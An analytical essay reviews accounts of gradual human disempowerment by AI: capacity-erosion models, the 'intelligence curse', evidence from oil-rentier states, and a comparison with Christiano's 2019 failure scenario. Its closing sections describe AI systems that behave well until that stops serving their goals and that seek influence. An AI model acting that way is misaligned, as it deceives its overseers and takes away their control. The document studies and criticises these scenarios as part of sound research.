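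In this model, people's capacity to challenge and change what AI recommends shrinks as they delegate more decisions. The assumed loss is 8 percent a year when people delegate every decision, plus 9 percent a year when they never use their capacity. Delegation also increases as capacity falls, which creates a feedback loop. If people delegate everything and never practice, their capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year, to about 6 percent of its original level after 15 years.

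Sahoo reports that capacity falls past the point of no return after 15 to 20 years with these values, 8 to 12 years with higher ones and 40 to 50 years with lower ones. He concludes that the existence of such a point does not depend on the particular values. But the model assumes the decline, because nothing in the equation can increase capacity. Any steady delegation eventually pushes capacity below any threshold, and the values only change how long this takes. One of his charts shows capacity recovering after reforms, which this equation cannot produce.

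Sahoo claims in his abstract to show by simulation that the mechanisms amplify one another across the economy, politics and culture. His equations have only one quantity for human capacity, and he describes the spread between the three systems in words. As historical evidence, he estimates that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Most of this fall happened before governments used much AI. He also says the 2007 figure was about 86 percent of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the government spent more than $2.7 trillion that year. Sahoo acknowledges that his model cannot represent sudden changes such as revolutions, and that one country's budget is not enough to validate it.

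None of these models shows that losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another in practice. The case for reinforcement relies on examples of one system influencing another, which show that it is possible. Testing it would require measuring people's influence over each system separately and checking whether a fall in one tends to precede a fall in the others.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by RAND, recommends that organizations and governments measure how much of each "decisive coalition" consists of humans. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. The paper recommends tracking this in many domains over time, because no single change may look catastrophic.

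Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organization could return decisions to people, which requires keeping human experts and institutional knowledge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a reason to measure this separately from people's current influence. People with little influence could later regain it, so their disempowerment is permanent only if they have also lost every realistic way to do so.

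## The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful actors lose their reason to invest in people once their income comes from AI. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, can save money by neglecting its citizens. Drago and Laine built their account of slow failure around this incentive, which they call the intelligence curse. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others at raising their people's living standards.

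### Origins

Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, published an early version of the argument in December 2024 as *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He was responding to the common belief that money would stop mattering once AI could do all the work. He expected capital, by which he meant factories, data centers and software as well as money, to matter more because AI would let its owners use it in place of workers. He thought that a rich enough economy could keep everyone comfortable, perhaps through a universal basic income, but he worried that society would have less incentive to care about people and that those who already held power would become harder to challenge. He later added a note clarifying that capital did not mean only money and that inequality between people was not his main worry.

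Drago named the idea in a January 2025 essay that compared general-purpose AI to oil. He expected a small elite to be in control and everyone else to struggle to meet basic needs. That April, Drago and Laine (2025) published *The Intelligence Curse*, a series that revised both their essays and added chapters on work, the social contract and possible remedies. They did not fully reconcile the two outlooks. In the chapter based on Laine's essay, the best case is something like a richer and more unequal Norway. In the chapter based on Drago's, they expect most people to be unable to support themselves unless the incentives change.

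### The argument step by step

Drago and Laine's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Powerful actors, meaning states, companies and other large organizations, invest in people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the actors stay in power, through votes or credible threats.
2. Labor-replacing AI makes capital a substitute for nearly all labor, so an employer can buy computing power and robots instead of paying people.
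3. People's work then brings in little money, and spending on their education, health or wages no longer pays for itself.
4. Powerful actors invest less in people and more in AI, and competitors overtake those that refuse.
5. Without earnings or needed work, people lose the bargaining power with which they could have forced a change of course.
6. The old incentive does not return, because AI keeps improving and, unlike oil, does not run out.

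Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the taxes she pays over her working life by $400,000. The government profits even if it doesn't care about her. If AI later does her work more cheaply, she pays little tax, and the government would bring in more by spending the $150,000 on a subsidy for a data center.

People often name teaching as a job that AI won't take, since parents want a human to look after their children. Drago and Laine accept that parents will still want human teachers, but argue that the state would have no financial reason to fund schools. This assumes that states fund schools for the revenue. The nineteenth-century governments that Paglayan studied funded them largely to prevent rebellion, and a government that still feared its citizens might keep schools open for that reason.

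Step 5 is crucial because step 1 gives two reasons for investing in people, and step 3 removes only one of them. Voters and rebels can threaten a government whether or not they earn anything. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine reply that such threats work because leaders need their citizens for an economy and a military.

Three separate predictions follow from these steps. Companies lose a reason to employ people, states lose a fiscal incentive to look after them, and the social order freezes, so that hardly anyone born without wealth can gain power. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. A country could automate all its companies and still look after everyone generously. It could also have a comfortable population and a frozen order, as in Laine's best case, or a neglected population ruled by elites who keep overthrowing one another.

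### Why companies would stop employing people

Drago and Laine illustrate the change with a company that bought its staff laptops in the 2000s. The laptops made workers more productive but couldn't replace them, because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English. In their example, an AI company offers the same firm a system in 2030 that does any junior employee's tasks 20 percent faster and 10 percent better for $10,000 a year, a saving they put at 80 percent or more. The chief executive may like the junior staff, but rivals that replace theirs will have lower costs.

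Drago and Laine call the resulting process "pyramid replacement", because large office-based companies have many junior employees and few senior ones. Each year such a company hires graduates, gives them its simplest tasks and promotes some of them as older colleagues leave. It can therefore shrink from the bottom simply by hiring fewer people. The process has six stages:

| Stage | What AI can do | What the company does |
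|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry-level work at a much lower cost | Hires fewer entry-level staff, usually without firing anyone |
| 2 | The same work with less supervision | Ends entry-level hiring and quickly reduces junior hiring |
| 3 | More complex work, and simple work better without junior staff involved | Lays off its most junior staff, often after a recession or a bad quarter, and begins to need fewer managers |
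| 4 | All tasks of medium length | Gives AI almost every role |
| 5 | All intellectual work, better without senior managers | Keeps only its top executives |
| 6 | Strategic decisions, better than the executives | In a few cases, the board replaces the executives too |

Stage 1 makes the later stages more likely, because a company that trains no juniors will soon be short of experienced managers and have more reason to automate their work. But each stage requires more capable AI than the one before. Drago and Laine call the last stage their most speculative. They think that long-term planning, taste and local knowledge could keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years, and that regulation, unions, cautious investors or the value of a prestigious human adviser could slow the process in some industries.

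The pattern fits manual work less well. In a September 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, rebroadcast by The Cognitive Revolution as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago guessed that manual jobs would disappear suddenly once capable robots existed, because many people in companies that do manual work have similar jobs. The host, Gus Docker, suggested that software might replace the managers first, since it can already handle invoices and schedules.

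Drago also mentioned a new study that found falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations where AI can do much of the work. In August 2026, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment for this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. This pattern is what stage 1 would look like. Docker asked how anyone could rule out other causes, such as interest rates, and Drago proposed comparing jobs that AI can already do with jobs it can't. This comparison would help identify the cause of stage 1, but it wouldn't show that the later stages will follow.

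If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, most companies would probably have little reason to employ many people. The wage models discussed earlier assume that AI will get that far, but this is an open question. The predictions about states and social mobility need further premises.

### Why outsiders could no longer rise

Money doesn't reliably buy success today. In his original essay, Laine illustrates this with two rocket companies. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion, and SpaceX started two years later with much less money. SpaceX still pulled far ahead, which Laine attributes to its intense culture and exceptional staff.

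Laine sees three obstacles to hiring very talented people. Employers who lack a talent themselves find it hard to recognize in others, such people are rare, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. AI would remove all three. Once one system proves to be an excellent researcher, anyone who can pay for the computers can run a copy of it. Copies compete with one another, so the price falls. A mathematician may refuse to spend her life on dull proofs for a software company, but the company can assign them to an AI system.

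If money can buy the best work, people who have only talent lose their advantage. Laine goes through the ways outsiders have gained influence. Founders might survive for a while by providing direction, but investors could eventually fund hundreds of AI-run startups without looking for a founder. Scientists face early competition because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek became influential partly because brilliant worldviews were rare, and AI could produce them in bulk. He expects politics to change least, since voters probably want human politicians, and politicians make the rules.

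The result would be a society in which a person's position depends on what their family owned when AI replaced labor. Laine imagines someone explaining their importance by saying that an uncle worked at OpenAI. Divisions between countries could become similarly fixed, because states would be reluctant to extend a basic income to foreigners and would lose their main economic reason to admit immigrants.

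Laine may underestimate how much people will still care about human achievement. Computers have beaten the world's best chess players since the late 1990s, but the best human players are still famous. Chess champions have little power, however, so the example is a better reply to his worry about ambition than to his worry about social change.

Laine considers it unlikely that taxes will redistribute wealth on a large scale. He cites *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Laine adds that countries and companies racing to use AI will all try to attract the owners of capital.

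Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagreed in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*. Voters may tolerate great fortunes while they believe capitalism drives growth, but he expects them to be less tolerant of unemployed plutocrats who might live forever. A government could tax capital until the return on capital fell below the economy's growth rate, and fortunes would then shrink relative to the economy.

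Small differences between these rates have large effects over time. Suppose the economy grows by 8 percent a year and a fortune earns 10 percent, all reinvested. After 50 years, the fortune's share of the economy is 2.5 times as large. If taxes reduce the return to 6 percent, the share falls to about 40 percent of what it was. The distribution of wealth therefore need not be permanent, but a government has to pass the tax and enforce it. Alexander thinks this is fairly likely as long as governments stay democratic and no AI company can overthrow them. Laine's argument is about what would happen to those conditions once voters had nothing but their votes to bargain with.

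*The AI 2040 epilogue*, a scenario about the far future, ends with some people buying up others' claims to galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by today's standards. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this happens only because people can trade the claims for assets on Earth. A society worried about permanent inequality could instead hand out claims that nobody can sell.

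### The fear of a permanent underclass

By 2026, the frozen order was a common worry in Silicon Valley, where people joked, or seriously believed, that they had only a few years to get rich before joining a "permanent underclass". In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander named Laine's essay as one of the inspirations for this talk and called trying to escape a waste of an important moment in history. He thinks that rule by a few oligarchs is unlikely compared with extinction or general abundance, and that ordinary people would be fine even under the oligarchs. *Against the permanent underclass* criticizes the phrase for frightening people into chasing money and giving them an excuse to help build powerful AI.

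In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander supported his optimism with figures. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 invested in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. People without savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistributed 1 percent of all wealth. He notes that in the United States, government already redistributes about 25 percent of income and charity about 2 percent.

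So even a government with much less reason to care about its citizens could afford to keep them comfortable. But the present 25 percent comes from a society whose government needs its workers, so we can't infer from it how much would remain if that need disappeared. The calculation also leaves out the possible rise in land and energy prices described earlier. And comfortable people could still be powerless, which was Laine's main concern.

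### Why states would stop investing, and the exceptions

Drago and Laine expect governments to depend increasingly on taxes from AI companies and companies that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine propose that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

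This sign is useful because anyone can check it, but it measures a state's exposure to the incentive rather than its effects. Norway already shows the sign and looks after its people unusually well. A government that raised corporate taxes to pay for a basic income would also show it.

Drago and Laine expect competition to make such a payment hard to sustain, since a country that taxes its AI companies to support citizens may fall behind one that lets them reinvest. They nevertheless accept that rentier states, which live mainly on rents such as oil revenue, sometimes treat their people well, and they discuss three ways this happens:

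- **Strong institutions.** Norway had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy and little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine regard this as a real escape, but a difficult one to copy, because few countries have such institutions and political freedom has been declining worldwide.
- **A diversified economy.** Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries because the world may stop buying so much oil. They think a state living on AI would have much less reason to do this, because AI does not run out and could do the work in the new industries too.
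- **Fear of revolt.** Oman's rulers, among others in the Gulf, built welfare states under credible threats to their power. Drago and Laine don't count this as an escape, because rulers still have an incentive to neglect people and can return to repression. AI surveillance and armed drones would also make a revolt less threatening.

*The Intelligence Curse* concludes that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse. This makes the argument much stronger for autocracies than for democracies. An autocrat with automated security forces could lose both reasons for investing in people at once, but an elected government would still face voters. For democracies, the argument is a prediction that elections will eventually stop constraining governments. It also concludes that good institutions alone would not be stable, so it recommends technologies meant to keep people economically useful.

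### Do incentives decide what governments do?

Drago and Laine argue that incentives shape societies in the long run but don't determine everything, and that culture and institutions can resist them for a long time. They draw on the historian Ian Morris, who connects societies' values to how they get their energy. Farming societies mostly became hierarchical, while industrial states gained from educated workers, prosperous consumers and free scientists.

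They also use a model by MacInnes and colleagues, in which states must choose among forms of society competitive enough to survive. Whether a new technology helps or harms people depends on how well the most competitive societies it makes possible treat them. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large armies, and power then spread and inequality fell.

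The model shows that technology can make a cruel society more competitive, but not that AI will, and the pressure it describes varies a great deal. Conquest has eliminated hardly any states since 1945, so a rich country could probably spend generously on its citizens and survive, even if it grew more slowly than its rivals. That would change if wars of conquest became common again.

AI might also free states from competition altogether. Drago and Laine consider three ways this could happen:

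- Great abundance could soften competition, but they doubt that greed or rivalry has a natural limit, and they regard any arrangement in which people have no power as unsafe.
- A single company or country could dominate the world, but nobody could correct it if it became corrupt.
- Better technology for reaching agreements could let states stop competing, but they expect it to arrive after AI has replaced most labor.

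A commenter on the post announcing *The Intelligence Curse* doubted the standard explanation of the resource curse, and the authors replied by citing political scientists who blame rulers' incentives. The commenter also argued that AI able to do every job could make weapons too, so its makers might lose control of it before mass unemployment mattered. The authors answered that they were describing a pressure that would exist in many possible futures, and that someone should work on it in case extinction doesn't come first.

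Another commenter thought that economic effects were too weak and slow to deserve priority, and that people were more likely to lose control through an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying. The authors replied that incentives could work quickly because rapid technological change speeds up competition, crises such as the World Wars can suddenly force states to adapt, and leaders who foresee the pressure can act before it arrives. The commenter answered that all three would speed up coups and propaganda at least as much.

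That reply seems right about timing. "The Intelligence Curse" also argued that coups become easier once people have no economic role, but a coup depends mainly on soldiers and police. A government could automate their work while most people still had jobs.

### Spending on people who bring in no revenue

Pensioners are also a test of Drago and Laine's argument, because governments support them without needing their work. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support retired people, take up about a third of US federal spending. Drago and Laine can explain this without abandoning step 1, since retired people vote. But the spending counts against any simple inference from step 3 to step 4, because these governments keep supporting citizens after the financial return has ended.

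In the 2025 interview, Docker asked Drago why the system that supports pensioners could not expand to cover everyone. Drago answered that pensioners have spent about 40 years working and paying in, and that workers won much of their present protection through the unrest around the New Deal, the US reforms of the 1930s. He believes that political power rests partly on economic value, and cited the lords whose property helped them force concessions from English kings. Like one of Kulveit's co-authors, he fears a world in which everybody is in a pensioner's position.

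His reply explains how pensions began better than why they continue. Pensioners can't strike, yet governments rarely cut their payments. The reply does point to a practical weakness, since payroll taxes fund most of Social Security and would shrink as AI replaced workers.

Britain's first state pension is harder to reconcile with step 1, because the government spent money on people who mostly brought it neither revenue nor votes. From 1909, it paid up to five shillings a week to people aged 70 and over with low incomes, who had not paid contributions toward the pension. Most recipients were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections.

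Many of them had sons who could do both, so this case has the weakness noted earlier, that relatives with leverage may have protected people who had none. Moral concern mattered too, since reformers had campaigned for years against poverty in old age. If the campaign or the sons' votes would have been enough without the sons' labor, an automated democracy might keep paying. But no democracy has yet held an election in which hardly any voters did work that the state or an employer needed.

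## What oil-dependent states show about the intelligence curse

Some governments already get most of their revenue from selling oil, which requires little work from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate what happens when a government depends less on its people, and Drago and Laine based the idea of the intelligence curse on the same comparison. Political scientists have studied oil states for more than fifty years and still disagree about how oil affects politics.

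### Rentier states and the resource curse

An economic rent is income beyond the cost of producing something, where that cost includes a normal return on the investment. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the rent is $60. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), a book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. In his version, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help generate it. Egypt's fees from the Suez Canal fit this definition. Coffee exports usually don't, because many farmers grow the coffee and private sellers receive the money.

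The term "resource curse" covers several claims, including one about economic growth. In 1995, the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries with more natural resources tended to grow more slowly. A possible reason is "Dutch disease", in which a resource boom raises the value of a country's currency and makes its other exports too expensive. The pattern has clear exceptions, and van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources: Curse or Blessing?*, asks why Botswana and Norway have done so much better than other resource-rich countries.

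The political scientist Michael Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. He also found that it increases some types of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict in poorer countries.

Drago and Laine's argument depends mainly on a third claim, that governments with resource wealth neglect their people. The three claims aren't always true of the same country. Kuwait is rich and gives its citizens generous benefits, but an emir rules it. Most of the statistical research is about democracy, so it is better evidence about whether citizens would keep political influence than about whether they would have schools and hospitals.

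### Does oil hinder democracy?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a state's oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for the state's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership, and for the year.

Each percentage point of GDP that came from oil exports lowered the predicted score by about 0.035. For Angola, where oil exports were 45 percent of GDP, the reduction was about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, which fits Beblawi's definition. The effect was smaller but still present when Ross allowed for features particular to the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. It was much larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field exporting $10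 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income were $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Ross then looked for the mechanism. Taxes and military budgets explain only a modest part of the pattern. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. However, the effect of tax changes faded within two or three years. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, which accounted for about 6 percent of the effect of oil, but they did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce.

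A more basic problem with the comparison is that Angola differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and no dataset records them all. Researchers can reduce this problem with "fixed effects", which in practice means comparing each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this problem the center of their criticism. They also argued that a country's reliance on resources depends on more than geology. A badly governed country, for example, may have few other industries, so oil makes up a large share of its economy. They assembled data going back to 1800, compared each country with its own past and found no resource curse. When they examined 53 resource-reliant states one by one, they concluded that resources had helped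 or made no difference to 45 of them.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data, also with fixed effects, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found no strong evidence of a curse before then and a pronounced one afterward. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person moved to democracy at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries moved to democracy more than twice as often as the oil producers. With a threshold of $500 per person, they did so five times as often.

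Andersen and Ross also thought that Haber and Menaldo had misread the 53 cases. Most of these states became somewhat more democratic, but states without oil made much more progress over the same period. The gains in the oil states therefore don't show that oil didn't hold back democracy.

They argue that the change happened because governments did not receive most of the money until the 1970s. Before that, a handful of large Western companies owned or controlled most oil production outside the West and kept most of the rents. Governments then nationalized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. On this account, a long dataset obscures the curse because it combines about 30 years in which states collected the rents with 175 in which they generally didn't.

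In their 2021 book-length review, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner accept that oil's effects vary over time but think they vary even more by region. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed results. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's similar finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without it.

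Smith and Waldner conclude that any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they suspect that even there it is partly an illusion. Small sheikhdoms with oil survived as independent states, but larger neighbors absorbed most of the similar ones without it, so the surviving monarchies have no fair comparison group. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse. Their objection also matters for the earlier results, because four of the eleven oil producers that Andersen and Ross follow from 1960 are monarchies on the peninsula.

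Oil money has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980, especially in the Gulf, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

A proponent of the intelligence curse could reply that the Gulf monarchies are the cases that matter, since their governments have needed citizens' taxes least, and the curse may appear only when that need has almost gone. But Ross estimates that each additional barrel does the most harm in countries with little oil. The data can't settle the question, since the states with the most oil per person also share a region, a form of government and a history of British protection.

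### Norway, Botswana and Oman

Individual countries show more clearly why similar revenues lead to different results. The table compares Norway, a rich democracy; Botswana, a democracy that was very poor when its boom began; and Oman, a Gulf monarchy. The last row gives Ross's 1995 figures, which count fuel for Norway and Oman and other minerals for Botswana.

| | Norway | Botswana | Oman |
|---|---|---|---|
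| Institutions when the boom began | A democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service; oil discovered in 1969 | An elected government from 1965, building on chiefs who consulted public assemblies; diamonds discovered in 1967 | A sultan with almost no modern administration; oil exports from 1967 |
| Who collects the rent | The state, through a 78 percent tax on oil profits and its own stakes in oil fields | The state, through taxes, royalties and a joint venture with the diamond company De Beers | The state, as majority owner of the main oil company |
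| How the state shares it | A national fund invests it abroad, and the government spends only a few percent a year | Schools, clinics, roads and a savings fund | Free schooling and health care, and many government jobs |
| Resource exports as a share of GDP | 13 percent | 35 percent | 38 percent |

The state collects most of the rent in all three countries, so state collection alone doesn't explain the differences in how they are governed. Norway and Botswana already had elected governments when the money arrived. According to Drago and Laine, Norway's fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person.

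Botswana is harder to dismiss as a special case than Norway, since it was among the poorest countries in the world at independence. Ross's estimates imply that mineral exports on its scale should lower a state's democracy score by about 1.6 points, but Botswana has held regular elections since the 1960s. In 2024, after a slump in diamond sales, voters removed the party that had governed since independence, which gave up power peacefully. But unemployment and inequality are very high, because diamond mining employs few people.

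The sultan of Oman still holds nearly all power, but his subjects are much better off than they were. Child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, which repeats the oil comparison, is therefore wrong to include Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Equatorial Guinea, another autocracy, earned about the same resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, but most of its people remained very poor. Its infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 deaths per 1,000 births between roughly 1971 and 2010.

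The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. They expect oil autocrats to enrich themselves and a small circle unless neglecting the population would endanger their rule. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, and he spent heavily on services while his army fought it. The threat of unrest still influenced the government in 2011, when it responded to protests by promising 50,000 new jobs.

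Oman therefore supports part of the intelligence curse argument. It shows that a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' taxes may still look after them, but mainly because he fears a rebellion. If machines could easily suppress one, Equatorial Guinea might be the better comparison.

### Workers, soldiers and customers

Oil states need few people to produce their revenue but many to do everything else. The Gulf monarchies have largely met this need with foreigners, who make up more than four fifths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Foreigners build the cities and staff the hospitals, while many citizens work in comfortable government jobs. Citizens are treated better even though the foreigners' work matters more. Citizens have free services and secure incomes, while many foreign workers have traditionally needed their employer's permission to change jobs.

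Citizenship, family ties and rulers' need for political support have protected Gulf citizens better than economic usefulness has protected migrants. This fits poorly with the idea that states look after the people whose work they need. The Gulf states also offer some reassurance about life after labor-replacing AI, since their citizens show that a population can live well on revenue that others produce. But these citizen populations are small and have enormous wealth per person, and their rulers still need some of them as officials and officers.

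Iran shows how much even an oil-funded ruler can depend on people. In 1978 the Shah had large oil revenues and one of the strongest armies in the region. Strikes by oil workers that autumn cut production by more than half, which hurt his government far more than losing ordinary taxes would have. The following February, the army's commanders declared the army neutral, and his government fell. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that oil money had left him without allies in any independent social class.

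Automated oil fields could not have gone on strike, and automated troops would have stayed neutral only if somebody had reprogrammed them. Ross found that oil exporters spend more on their armed forces without having more soldiers, which suggests that oil money can buy better weapons but can't remove the need for people to use them. Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier governments use their wealth to keep the military loyal. A government with AI might need far fewer loyal people, which makes the AI case worse than the oil case. The AI case is also worse for education, because an oil state can still gain by training people for other industries, whereas AI would do that work too.

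Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, who earn their money in economies that run on human labor, so a ruler can neglect his own people without losing buyers. AI companies, by contrast, sell much of their output at home, to firms whose own customers are mostly people with wages. A government that lives on taxes from AI would therefore have a reason to keep those people solvent, at least at first. Drago and Laine expect this reason to fade as companies trade more with one another and less with the public. If that happened everywhere, there would also be no foreign economies still running on human work, whose governments and consumers might put pressure on a country that neglected its people.

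### Who receives the rent

A rent lasts only if the thing sold stays scarce. Oil is profitable because good fields are rare and exporters have agreed to limit production. Several companies already sell similar AI models, and others release models that anyone can run. If competition pushed the price of AI down to the cost of running it, much of the gain would go to users. The remaining rents might go to the owners of chips, energy and land. That would weaken the comparison with a single state-owned oil company, although it wouldn't restore lost wages.

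Even if large rents persist, they will go first to companies. Drago and Laine call AI developers the "new rentiers" because they could take a cut of all economic activity. In oil's history, the political effects that Andersen and Ross describe appeared only after governments took the rents from companies. This suggests that AI might do less to strengthen autocrats if private firms keep the money. But this isn't very reassuring, because citizens in the period before governments took the rents still worked, paid taxes and served in armies, and had to contend with powerful foreign companies.

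Many governments could be in a worse position than a rentier state. A country without a leading AI company would lose taxes on wages as its firms bought AI from abroad, and multinational companies can move their profits to places with low taxes. It would resemble a country that imports oil. Drago and Laine worry that leaders with plenty of revenue will have no reason to look after people, but this country's leaders might want to and be unable to afford it.

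Countries that do host AI companies face a different problem. If they collect too little, the companies keep the wealth, but if they collect enough to support everyone, their governments come to depend on AI revenue as oil states depend on oil. Norway has collected most of its oil rents for decades and stayed democratic, but about 70 percent of its government's revenue still comes from other sources, mainly taxes on an economy in which most adults work.

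## What the 2019 account and its successors each assume

The evidence from oil states matters for both accounts published in 2025, because both predict that a government will neglect citizens it no longer needs. It matters much less for Christiano's 2019 account, in which people lose control to defective AI systems whether or not anyone still needs human work.

The table compares Christiano's essay, *What failure looks like*, with the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues and the 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine.

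| | 2019 essay | 2025 paper | 2025 essay series |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong first | Trial and error serves measurable proxies better than it serves what people want | AI takes over work and thought in the economy, culture and the state, which then need people less | Companies replace workers with AI, and powerful actors stop earning money from people |
| Must AI be misaligned? | Yes, because nobody has solved intent alignment | No, each system may do what its user asks | No, AI obeys its owners |
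| Does any system seek power? | Some AI systems do in Part II, but none has to in Part I | No AI system has to, though states may put their own survival first | No AI system has to, but people who already have power want to keep it |
| Role of human labor | None | It keeps institutions serving people and makes strikes and votes effective | It brings in revenue for the powerful and gives everyone else bargaining power |
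| Who loses | Everyone, including investors and leaders | Humanity as a whole, including leaders who keep their titles | Most people, while the owners of capital and AI stay on top |
| How the end comes | Slowly with no clear turning point, or abruptly when many systems fail together | Slowly, with no trigger needed | Gradually or suddenly, ending in anything from a comfortable but frozen society to extinction |
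| What would prevent it | Solving intent alignment | Measuring and limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's, and learning to align whole societies | Protecting against AI disasters without centralizing power, spreading AI widely, and strengthening democracy |

### Aligned with whom?

Whether slow failure requires misaligned AI depends partly on whose wishes count. Christiano's intent alignment concerns one system and its operator. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more widely, to include whether economies and states do what people in general want. A program that evicts tenants exactly as a landlord wishes has intent alignment, but whether it is aligned in the wider sense also depends on what the tenants and everyone else want.

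"Gradual Disempowerment" uses alignment in something close to Christiano's sense when it says that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". Each system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. The paper suggests that this may be harder to prevent than AI with openly harmful goals.

Drago and Laine describe alignment as making AI pursue the goals its creators give it. Their intelligence curse argument assumes that alignment research succeeds well enough for owners to trust AI with the work, because a company can't replace its staff with software that ignores instructions. Christiano's catastrophe, by contrast, follows if that research fails.

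Misaligned AI still matters in the essays because it could frighten governments into bad policy. Drago and Laine distinguish five kinds of "warning shot", meaning an AI incident that alerts people to worse dangers. They expect two to push governments toward centralizing control of AI: a major attack by a person using AI, and a catastrophe that a rogue system causes or nearly causes. They think such centralization is the most likely way to trigger the curse. Christiano worried instead that people might never get a large enough warning.

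### From influence-seeking to incentive-driven drift

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, some AI systems understand their situation well enough to behave nicely until doing so no longer serves their goals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence through individuals and institutions following local incentives, without AI this sophisticated or "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs".

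They give three examples from the present. Companies that build AI have a financial reason to oppose some regulation. States compete in AI research for economic and strategic advantage. Some people try to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with chatbots because they want such relationships themselves. Each of these groups has an ordinary reason to push toward humanity losing influence, and none of them has to want that outcome.

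The 2025 accounts still involve power-seeking, but by organizations and people rather than AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state run by AI might become totalitarian, pursue its own survival and treat its citizens as a threat to manage. Drago and Laine expect the newly powerful to spend vast resources to secure their position.

Christiano had allowed for this change. His examples of things that expand their own influence include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He also wrote that his concern would be the same if the dangerous reasoning were spread across a whole economy of interacting agents, or if engineers were adjusting an automated company by hand. But his account still requires something that reasons about the world and seeks influence. Incentive-driven drift does not, since a company may replace its managers only because a rival did.

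In both accounts, companies can fail people by pursuing profit. Christiano's companies increase profit by manipulating their customers. In the 2025 paper, even scrupulously honest companies could stop serving people who have little left to spend. Better auditors might prevent the manipulation, but they would do nothing to keep companies serving people with little money.

Reliable AI could even speed up the drift. Kulveit and colleagues list control among the reasons states would automate their bureaucracies. Human officials sometimes build power bases, take bribes or refuse orders on principle, and AI systems that a state controls do not. Perfectly obedient AI police would remove one reason for governments to keep human officers, the risk of AI police running amok, as in Christiano's account.

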